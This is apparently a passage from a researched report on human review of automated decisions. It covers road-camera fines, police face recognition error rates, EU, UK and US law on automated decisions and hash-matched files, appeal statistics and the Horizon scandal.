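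Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), which outside consultants prepared, describes how the checks worked when the department still did them itself. One official judged each case and another did "quality assurance" on that decision. The officials often discussed pictures together and told the consultants that this was vital to their work. Such discussions probably make the treatment of drivers more consistent, but they also make it more likely that two people will share a mistake.

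The Queensland Audit Office listed human review among the controls that support accuracy and fairness, and said that it confirmed potential offences before any decision. But the office also found that the transport department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment and still needed to assess how effective its controls were. At Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, called keeping humans in the loop "an important control". These assessments do not measure how many wrong fines the reviewers prevented.

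### The drivers whom the software passes over

About 205.7 million of the software's assessments in 2024 never reached the company's reviewers. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, when the software finds no possible offence, it excludes the images from further analysis, and the system generally deletes them soon afterwards. The ordinary process therefore lets reviewers correct false flags but not find offences the software missed.

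Even a low miss rate could leave many offences undetected. If the software overlooked an offence in one of every 1,000 of those assessments, it would have missed about 206,000 offences, more than the number of fines.

The department audits the system every week to check whether the software's results agree with human assessments. An official from the audit office told the parliamentary committee that the findings are used to train the software. The published descriptions do not cover how staff choose the images to audit. The sample may include some that the software did not flag, but if it doesn't, the audits cannot detect cases the software missed.

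Some errors also occur outside the photographs that people review. Between November 2021 and August 2023, a design fault caused the Queensland system to wrongly give some drivers double demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences. The fault came to light during an analysis of offences already issued, according to Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* reports that it affected almost 2,000 drivers and led to 626 wrongful licence suspensions. The reviewers could have judged every one of those photographs correctly, and having more people check the seatbelt would not have helped. Someone comparing the penalties with the law could have found the fault.

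### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from June to October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police were looking for. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The police made 122 arrests and gave the error rate as 0.00065 per cent.

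That figure is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives an error rate of 3.1 per cent, almost 5,000 times as high. Both rates are correct. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van may want to know that there was one wrong alert for about every 153,000 scans, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know that about one in 32 alerts was wrong.

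Earlier in the trial, the error rate was also much lower per scan than per alert. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported 8 wrong alerts after three months, which was 0.0009 per cent of 905,117 scans but 3.8 per cent of 209 alerts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported 2 wrong alerts out of 33, or 6 per cent, in the first week. The fall from 6 to 3.8 per cent may reflect a real improvement, but with so few errors it could easily be chance.

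The rate per scan also makes a busy location look good. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. If the rate of wrong alerts per scan was the same there as in the whole trial, one or two of those alerts, roughly 10 per cent, would have been wrong. Officers there would then have had more reason to doubt an alert than officers elsewhere, despite using the same software with the same error rate per scan.

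Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third denominator, the number of people arrested. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he said that the true error rate would be known only after the 122 people's cases had gone through court, and that it would be 50 per cent if half of them were not convicted. Convictions could help to show whether the police were looking for the right people, but they are a poor test of whether the cameras recognised them. If the software correctly recognises a woman with an outstanding warrant and a court later acquits her, the match was still right.

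The police say that officers checked every alert before acting, considering the similarity score and how alike the images were. But the commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person and none to an arrest. On his account, officers caught all nine errors only when they talked to the person. The on-screen check therefore removed no errors, unless the police count excludes alerts that officers dismissed on screen, in which case the software made more than nine mistakes.

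The conversation probably worked better because the person could give a name and proof of identity. It also meant that police questioned nine people because of a computer error, and Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre pointed out that such questioning could lead to detention or investigation.

Nine cases are too few to show that the conversations are safe. Even if officers wrongly arrested one in ten of the people the software misidentified, there would be a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of no wrongful arrests in nine such cases.

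### Accuracy claims in Britain

British police forces have published similar figures. Essex Police made 383,356 match attempts in 38 deployments between October 2023 and early 2025, with 61 alerts and one wrong match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which gives the system's accuracy as 99.9997 per cent. An error rate of one alert in 61, or 1.6 per cent, is a good result, but the accuracy figure is close to meaningless. If the 60 people correctly matched were the only people on the watchlist who walked past, a system that never raised an alert would have been 99.98 per cent accurate, because it would have been right about everyone else.

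In 2017, 2,554 of South Wales Police's 2,632 facial recognition alerts (97 per cent) were wrong, but by 2022 the number of wrong alerts had fallen to zero, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). An officer who assumed that an alert was probably correct would usually have been mistaken in 2017, but might have been right in 2022. Evidence about how well people reviewed the early alerts therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the newer system, or vice versa.

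| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong share of scans | Wrong share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017 | | 2,632 | 2,554 | | 97% |
| Essex, October 2023 to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The threshold probably accounts for some of these differences. South Wales Police's system now raises an alert only at a score of 0.64 or more. The National Physical Laboratory studied the same supplier's software for London's Metropolitan Police and found that false matches increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. It found no statistically significant bias between demographic groups at 0.6 or above.

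A force that reports no wrong alerts may have excellent software, or may have set the threshold so high that the software misses most of the wanted people who walk past. The Western Australian system immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not trigger an alert, so the police cannot later count the wanted people it missed. They could estimate how many it misses by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras at busy times.

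### What a deployer has to publish

A police force or transport department that relies on human review makes a claim about *a* and *b*, but rarely gives a number for either. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, the traffic lawyer Avinash Singh complains that drivers have no transparent way to verify how thorough the review of Australia's road cameras is. Singh has a commercial interest in disputed fines, but he is right that assuring drivers that trained people look at each picture is not enough. Outsiders would need at least four kinds of figures.

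The deployer should report how many flags each reviewer or stage receives and rejects, and how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first. A rejection rate alone cannot establish accuracy. The company's reviewers in Queensland rejected about 95 per cent of what they saw, which could reflect careful review, a very sensitive detector or both. The deployer should therefore also publish reviewers' results on planted test cases, which give direct estimates of *a* and *b*.

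At ten seconds each, 2.7 million reviews would take 7,500 hours, enough work for four or five full-time staff. At a minute each, they would take 45,000 hours and about 26 staff. A reviewer can reasonably dismiss an empty hand in two seconds but may need several minutes for a dark object near the driver's ear, so an average could hide large differences. A deployer should report the spread of review times and show confirmed flags separately, because those lead to a penalty. This need not take much extra work. The company behind the Queensland cameras already kept detailed logs of its reviewers' work, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, but the department had asked to see them only occasionally.

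Errors found later show what reviewers missed, and here too the denominator matters. *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* (Lam Giang, 2026) reports that Western Australia's road cameras led to nearly 54,000 seatbelt fines in about six months, and that officials told reporters they had withdrawn fewer than 4 per cent of them. But only about 3,400 drivers had asked for a review, and roughly 60 per cent of those succeeded. The officials took the low withdrawal rate to mean that most people accepted they had done wrong, though some may just have found it easier to pay. The drivers who asked for a review probably had better cases than the rest, so the real error rate is likely between the two percentages, provided that the fines were withdrawn because of mistakes and not out of leniency or because of a late medical certificate.

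The same problem affects a figure from New South Wales that the Queensland consultants quoted, a fall in reported errors from 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The figure includes only errors that somebody reported or successfully challenged. To find the others, a deployer would have to have someone who did not know the original decisions re-examine a random sample of confirmed flags. The consultants recommended that Queensland track the accuracy of its final checks over time and publish the results.

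To estimate how many offences the system misses, the deployer needs to sample both the flags that reviewers rejected and the images that the software never flagged. If Queensland checked 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged images and found no offences, it could be 95 per cent confident that the software overlooked fewer than about 3 offences in every 10,000 assessments. That would still allow for as many as 62,000 missed offences a year, so a precise estimate would need a much larger sample. Keeping pictures of people whom nobody suspects intrudes on their privacy, but a small sample with the faces and number plates removed would be enough, and the department could delete it after the check.

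It also matters who counts the errors. The Western Australian police are evaluating their own face-recognition trial, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* argues that they are unlikely to contradict the success they have already announced. An outside evaluator would be better. Failing that, the police could publish the raw counts from every deployment, including alerts that officers dismissed without approaching anyone, so that others could calculate the error rates.

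## When the law counts human involvement as real

An organisation can gain a legal advantage by employing human reviewers, even if it has never measured their accuracy. Under European data protection law, a company's customers may have fewer rights when a person confirms the software's output than when the software decides alone. In parts of the United States, police can open a suspicious file without a warrant if someone at Google has looked at it, but not if only Google's software has scanned it. Lawmakers and judges therefore have to define human involvement, and they have mostly done so without considering how often reviewers are right.

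### A right that depends on the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In each case the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, which includes the biometric data that face-matching software uses to identify people.

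Suppose the chain of shops in the earlier example let its software ban people automatically and had a lawful basis to do so. A woman whom the software mistook for a thief could insist that a person review her case. Now suppose the chain pays someone to click "confirm" on every flag. It can argue that the software no longer decides alone, so Article 22 does not apply. The woman would keep the GDPR's general rights to see her personal data and have errors corrected. But she might lose the specific right to contest the ban, even though the clicking did not make the match more reliable.

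Europe's data protection authorities state in their joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company can easily show that it gave its reviewers this authority, but it is harder to establish whether they use it, particularly for a customer who never sees them at work.

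### The credit score in SCHUFA

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what happened to people after the software had produced its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

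If that was right, OQ had no way to get the score explained, because SCHUFA had the explanation but said it had decided nothing, and the lender had made the decision but could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The judges held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. On the effects, they relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way, since companies could otherwise get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

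They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody invokes it. This could help people who never learn that software flagged them, provided a regulator investigates.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. But according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), it was not obvious that a score could be a decision. The judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, so different evidence might have led to a different result. They also gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

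The chain of shops shows that this test, which measures how much the software influences the outcome, is a poor guide to how many people the process wrongs. The chain's reviewer rejected more than 930 of 1,000 flags, so flags rarely led to bans. Yet 29 per cent of the flags she confirmed were for the wrong person. If the chain bought far better software that sent her 990 true flags and 10 false ones, she would confirm about 94 per cent of them. That would begin to resemble SCHUFA, although hardly anyone she banned would be innocent.

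A shop might also argue that a face match only identifies someone, whereas the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" such as reliability or behaviour. Article 22 is worded more broadly and covers automated processing "including profiling", not profiling alone. SCHUFA was a clear case of profiling, so it does not settle the point.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more cautious approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation. It proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system decides alone and organise oversight accordingly. For example, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the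 final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

### What a company has to explain

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

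The judges held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

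That is more than SCHUFA offered OQ, but a man whom the software has mistaken for a thief needs the picture it matched to him more than he needs an explanation. The GDPR gives him a general right to a copy of his personal data, whether or not a human was involved. But if the match is wrong, the picture shows somebody else, so the shop could claim that it isn't his data. His best answer is that the picture became his personal data when the shop linked it to his name.

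### Police decisions

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers data that police and prosecutors use in criminal matters, including decisions about whether to arrest someone. Each member state has to put it into national law. Article 11 requires states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

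Article 11 makes no exception for a suspect's consent, so in that respect it is stricter than the GDPR. But the only safeguard it specifically requires is the right to human intervention. The right to challenge the decision appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. The directive's list of what people may find out about their data also omits the logic behind the decision.

An officer usually decides whether to make an arrest after a match, so Article 11 seldom applies on its face. Daniel, the wrongly matched warehouse worker, would have to argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the officers relied so heavily on the match that the match was in effect the decision. The similar wording gives him a basis for that argument. Police would reply that a reviewer had compared the photographs first, and a court would have to consider whether that comparison could have changed the outcome.

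### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

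The Act also relaxed the rule. An organisation may now let software alone make many significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including the biometric data used in face matching.

The British test concerns what the reviewer did, whereas SCHUFA concerned what happened to the applicants. Suppose a bank employee reads every file carefully and agrees with the score 98% of the time. Her involvement would probably be meaningful under the British test. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score might still be an automated decision, because a poor score almost always leads to refusal. The British approach is fairer to a bank whose staff do their job properly, but the bank holds the evidence of how they do it.

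Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, predates the Act but describes a proper review more fully. Under the guidance, reviewers should not apply recommendations as a matter of routine. They should weigh them alongside other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to go against them. These conditions are sensible, but the Australian passport officers who were right about only 48 per cent of their candidate lists might have met all of them.

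British police work under the same definition, with an extra exemption. They can skip the safeguards when this is necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be after the decision has caused harm.

### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight in advance by placing duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, though the face-matching experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough.

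Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be sufficient for the system to log their separate checks automatically. The article does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second, who may simply follow it if "separately" means only that two people logged in and clicked.

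EU or national law can also remove the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can lead to detention or deportation. An exception may be justified for an officer with a live alert and no colleague nearby, but the police who arrested Daniel six weeks after the theft had plenty of time to find a second reviewer.

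Article 26 forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a face search on recorded footage. The word "solely" causes the same problem here as in the GDPR, because police can claim that a decision had human involvement if any officer looked at the match.

Article 86, on the right to an explanation, does not contain that word. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Daniel could ask for an explanation even if a reviewer and two detectives had agreed with the software. But EU or national law can restrict the right, and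 an explanation would not oblige the police to reconsider.

The duties in Article 14, like the Act's logging duties, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk category, so people may have to wait as long to use it.

### When nobody has opened the file

American constitutional law gives weight to a person having looked at the material for a different reason. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies. Police generally need a warrant to open private files. Under the *private search* doctrine, however, if a company searches a customer's belongings on its own initiative and reports what it found, police may repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did.

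Two Supreme Court cases show how far the government can go without a warrant after a private search. In *Walter* (1980), a shipment of films reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light but couldn't make out what it showed. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector. The Court held that they had gone beyond the private search and needed a warrant. In *Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers found bags of white powder in a damaged parcel and called in a drug agent. The Court held that he could reopen the parcel without a warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance.

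Google and other online services look for child sexual abuse material by comparing a file's hash with the hashes of files that an employee has already viewed and classified. When two hashes match, Google sometimes has an employee open the new file and sometimes reports it unopened to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards reports to police. An officer who then opens the file may be repeating Google's search, as in *Jacobsen*, or starting a new one, as in *Walter*.

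In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Lowers*, a case about 156 files that somebody uploaded to a Google Drive account in 2019. All of them matched hashes on Google's list. A Google employee and an employee of the national center each opened the same 31 files. Months later Jennifer Rider, a detective in Virginia, opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant.

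Two of the three judges held that Rider had needed a warrant. They reasoned that a hash does not show what is in a picture, so Rider learned something by looking that Google had not learned from its scan. Google's employees might have seen the same images before, but only in someone else's files. Nico Lowers, the defendant, could not have objected to a search of another person's files, and by the same logic the government could not use that search to defeat his privacy in his own.

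Prosecutors had also failed to prove that the matching was reliable. They had told the trial court that no hearing was necessary. On appeal their lawyer cited odds of more than one in 9.2 quintillion, but conceded that no expert had given evidence of this in the case. A Google employee indicated in an affidavit that the system could match "very similar" images as well as identical ones.

Lowers still lost his appeal. Police had used Rider's descriptions to obtain a warrant for his parents' home, where they found no illegal material. His father mentioned that a son had moved to North Carolina, and Lowers later agreed to a search of his phone. The judges considered the unlawful search too remote from the evidence used to convict him.

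Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's email accounts, one of them based on a hash match alone, and a police officer opened all four without a warrant. The judges reasoned that Google had "simply used a computer to save one flesh-and-blood individual the trouble" of confirming what another had already concluded. They rejected the comparison with the film boxes in *Walter* because a computer calculates a hash from the whole content of the file. They also had evidence that the Fourth Circuit lacked. An investigator had testified, without contradiction, that two files with the same hash are the same file.

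| Federal appeal court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open a matched file that no employee has opened? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |

Courts disagree over whether a judge must approve a police search that follows a match. Those that require a warrant do not treat the match as weak evidence. The Second Circuit wrote that Google's match may well have given police probable cause, which they need to obtain a warrant.

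Both sides' arguments depend partly on the kind of hash. With an exact hash, two different pictures will almost never match by accident, and the Eleventh Circuit seems to have been dealing with an exact hash. Companies also use hashes that tolerate small changes, so that cropping a picture slightly doesn't prevent a match, but these can also match pictures that are merely similar. The argument for treating a match as equivalent to a person looking at the picture is much weaker for these hashes.

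Even a perfect match shows only that two files are the same. If the employee who classified the original made a mistake, every later match will repeat it. If employees misclassify one picture in 1,000, and two different files match by accident once in nine quintillion comparisons, almost every false flag will come from employees' mistakes. In a 2024 Ninth Circuit case that the Fourth Circuit cites, for example, Facebook had reported a match for material that did not meet the federal definition, and an FBI agent had opened the images without a warrant.

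Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, police may open a file without a warrant once someone else has visually inspected it. The court set no standard for that inspection, although it noted the lack of evidence on how accurate Google's reviewers were. A two-second glance would apparently be enough, so a cursory human check could deprive someone of a legal protection, as it could under Article 22. The Eleventh Circuit would allow police to act on less, and expressly left open whether a private search has to involve a human. That question could matter when software flags a new picture that no employee has classified.

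State courts face the same problem. Nobody at Snapchat or the national center had watched the video in Michael Gasper's case before police did, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The center had only matched it to "visually similar files" that its staff had viewed earlier. Wisconsin's supreme court nevertheless held that police had stayed within the scope of the private search. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed that Gasper could not have the evidence excluded, but she thought the investigator had exceeded that scope because a match did not reveal to Snapchat exactly what happened in the video, Courthouse News reported.

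Gasper petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April 2026, giving it an opportunity to resolve the split. Wisconsin waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). The state filed its brief opposing the petition in June.

### Should the law rely on human oversight at all?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the software, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful.

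Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and add their own biases, much as the volunteers and professionals in the experiments did. His second objection is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it legitimises flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who checks it. Such a rule also gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

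He proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The EDPS defends human review but agrees with critics that merely adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and that organisations should not use it to deflect accountability. It concludes that oversight can work if organisations structure it carefully and give reviewers real power. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. On this view, Ofqual's mistake was to give its advisers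 no authority. Green could reply that authority is necessary but that an agency should still have to show what its reviewers achieve with it.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price also criticise lawmakers for adding people to automated systems without working out what those people should do. But they point out that catching errors is only one possible role. A person can also give reasons for a decision, slow the process down, or treat the individual with a respect that software cannot offer. An agency that tested only its reviewers' accuracy would miss these benefits. They seem secondary when a flag is false, since a courteous explanation does little for a man arrested for a theft he didn't commit.

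Green faces a harder problem if the agency cannot prove its case. Police who are barred from using face matching will still look for the thief, perhaps by showing photographs to a witness, and witnesses also pick out innocent people. A poorly checked match could be better than a witness's choice, or it could be worse because the software searches many more faces. In its evidence, the agency should therefore compare the software and its reviewers with what officials would do without them.

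The effort of gathering evidence about reviewers is a weaker objection. If a team of reviewers correctly rejected all of 150 representative false flags planted in their ordinary work, the police could be 95 per cent confident that the team accepts fewer than 2 per cent of such flags. A passport officer who checks 60 lists a day would check 150 in two and a half days. The police would also need to plant some true flags, because a team that rejected everything would otherwise pass. They would have to repeat the test whenever the software or the reviewers changed.

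## How challenges are decided on appeal and in court

When nobody has tested an agency's reviewers, an error may be discovered only if the person who was flagged objects. The objection usually goes first to the organisation that made the decision, then to an outside body, and last to a court. Each stage takes more time and money than the one before, though more of the records tend to become available at the later stages.

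### What the second human sees

In Queensland, a driver fined for holding a phone receives copies of the photographs. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, the driver can ask for a review or go to court, and someone fined over a seatbelt can send evidence of a medical exemption. A reviewer who receives only a denial has little reason to disagree with the people who approved the fine, because she is looking at the same photographs. A doctor's letter gives her new evidence, since a photograph can't show a medical exemption.

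Before enforcement began in November 2021, the department sent warning letters without pictures. The letters recorded no offence, but drivers could not check whether they were right. State law does let anyone facing prosecution inspect the image or video. The burden of proof is also clearer in court, where the prosecution must prove the offence. At the review stage, the driver in practice has to persuade an official that the official's own colleagues made a mistake.

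The EU's Digital Services Act sets out similar stages for online platforms. A platform that removes a post must give its reasons and disclose whether software detected the post. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The Act does not require the person who handles the complaint to look at more than the first reviewer did. A user who loses can turn to a certified outside body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. That body needs to see the removed post, which the platform holds. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body in Dublin, rules for the user by default if the platform fails to supply it.

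Universities generally have to show that misconduct was more likely than not, but in practice a text detector can shift the burden of proof to the student. When a plagiarism checker flags a passage, an appeal panel can compare it with the source that the student supposedly copied. A detector for machine-written text gives a percentage with no source to compare, so the panel asks the student for proof. Australian Catholic University, for example, asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories. Turnitin, which sells the detector that the university used, warns against relying on the score alone.

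American public bodies have a stricter duty to disclose their evidence when they seriously harm someone on the basis of disputed facts, so that the person can try to show it is untrue. *Contestability*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, traces this principle through *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City had stopped a man's welfare payments without a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to state their case in person, since many could not prepare a written one or pay someone to do it.

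The same principle applies to automated matches. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Michigan had refused assistance to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly showed outstanding felony warrants against them. They sued for denial of due process and won. But due process binds only the government, so a shopper banned by a private chain would need to challenge the ban under another law.

### Who challenges, and who wins

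The share of drivers who challenge a fine can be far lower than the success rate among those who do. Official figures from Western Australia show that about 6 per cent of drivers with a seatbelt-camera fine asked for a review, and roughly 60 per cent of those who asked succeeded.

According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly two years under the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Outside bodies handled some 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The higher rate does not show that outside bodies are better at spotting errors, because they see different cases, brought by people who cared enough to persist, and some users may win because the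 platform sent nothing. Both rates also include decisions in which software played little part.

There is less data on student appeals. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them involving AI, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university called those figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, and it stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The university dropped those cases before finding anyone guilty, so that quarter isn't a success rate on appeal. It also includes referrals that didn't involve a detector.

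People sometimes leave a detection unchallenged for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, so a low challenge rate doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation's decisions were sound. A student, for example, may accept a mild penalty because she fears a harsher one.

Two cities can have the same challenge and success rates even if one issues wrong fines five times as often as the other. Suppose each city issues 1,000 camera fines. In the first, 100 fines are wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly fined drivers objects. In the second, 20 are wrong, and half of those drivers object. In each city, nine drivers who did break the law also object. Both cities therefore receive 19 challenges and, if reviewers decide them all correctly, cancel 10 fines. Each city can report that fewer than 2 per cent of drivers objected, while drivers' lawyers can report that more than half of the objections succeeded.

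The missing quantity is the error rate among people who say nothing. Let *q* be the share of decisions that people challenge, *s* the share of challenges that succeed, and *u* the share of unchallenged decisions that are wrong. If every successful challenge corrects a real error and every real error that someone challenges is corrected, the overall error rate is

*e* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

In Western Australia, *qs* was about 3.8 per cent. That would be the whole error rate if none of the drivers who did not challenge their fines had been wrongly fined. The error rate would be 8.5 per cent if one in twenty of those drivers had been wrongly fined, and about 22 per cent if one in five had. The officials' figures fit all three possibilities equally well. Stewart's sample of lawsuits has the same gap, since it leaves out people who did not sue.

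### The presumption that the computer was working

Another obstacle in the criminal courts of England and Wales is the presumption that a computer was working properly until somebody produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out this common-law rule. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought that this requirement served "no useful purpose". The section's repeal took effect in 2000.

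The presumption can be rebutted. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant who shows that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden back to the side relying on it. This is hard to do because the fault reports and system logs needed to raise that doubt usually belong to the prosecutor or the developer.

Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran local post offices, used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, which could show that money was missing when it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It counts only 90 such convictions in the previous eleven years. The Post Office, the supposed victim of the theft, brought most of the prosecutions itself and controlled the records. An Act of Parliament quashed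 the Horizon convictions en masse in May 2024.

The Ministry of Justice blamed what happened to the subpostmasters on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the legal presumption that computers are reliable could stop a party from misleading a court. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on the Post Office Scandal website, says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, but that critics still see the rule as reversing the burden of proof.

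A presumption that a computer is reliable can do harm even when nobody cites it, because it decides the issue when neither side has evidence about the computer. A subpostmaster who could not get the error logs had to explain a shortfall that had never existed. If the Post Office had first had to show that Horizon was reliable, it might still have misled the court, but it would have had to make specific claims that an expert could test. The Post Office's concealment seems to have done more direct damage than the presumption, but the presumption made the concealment easier to get away with.

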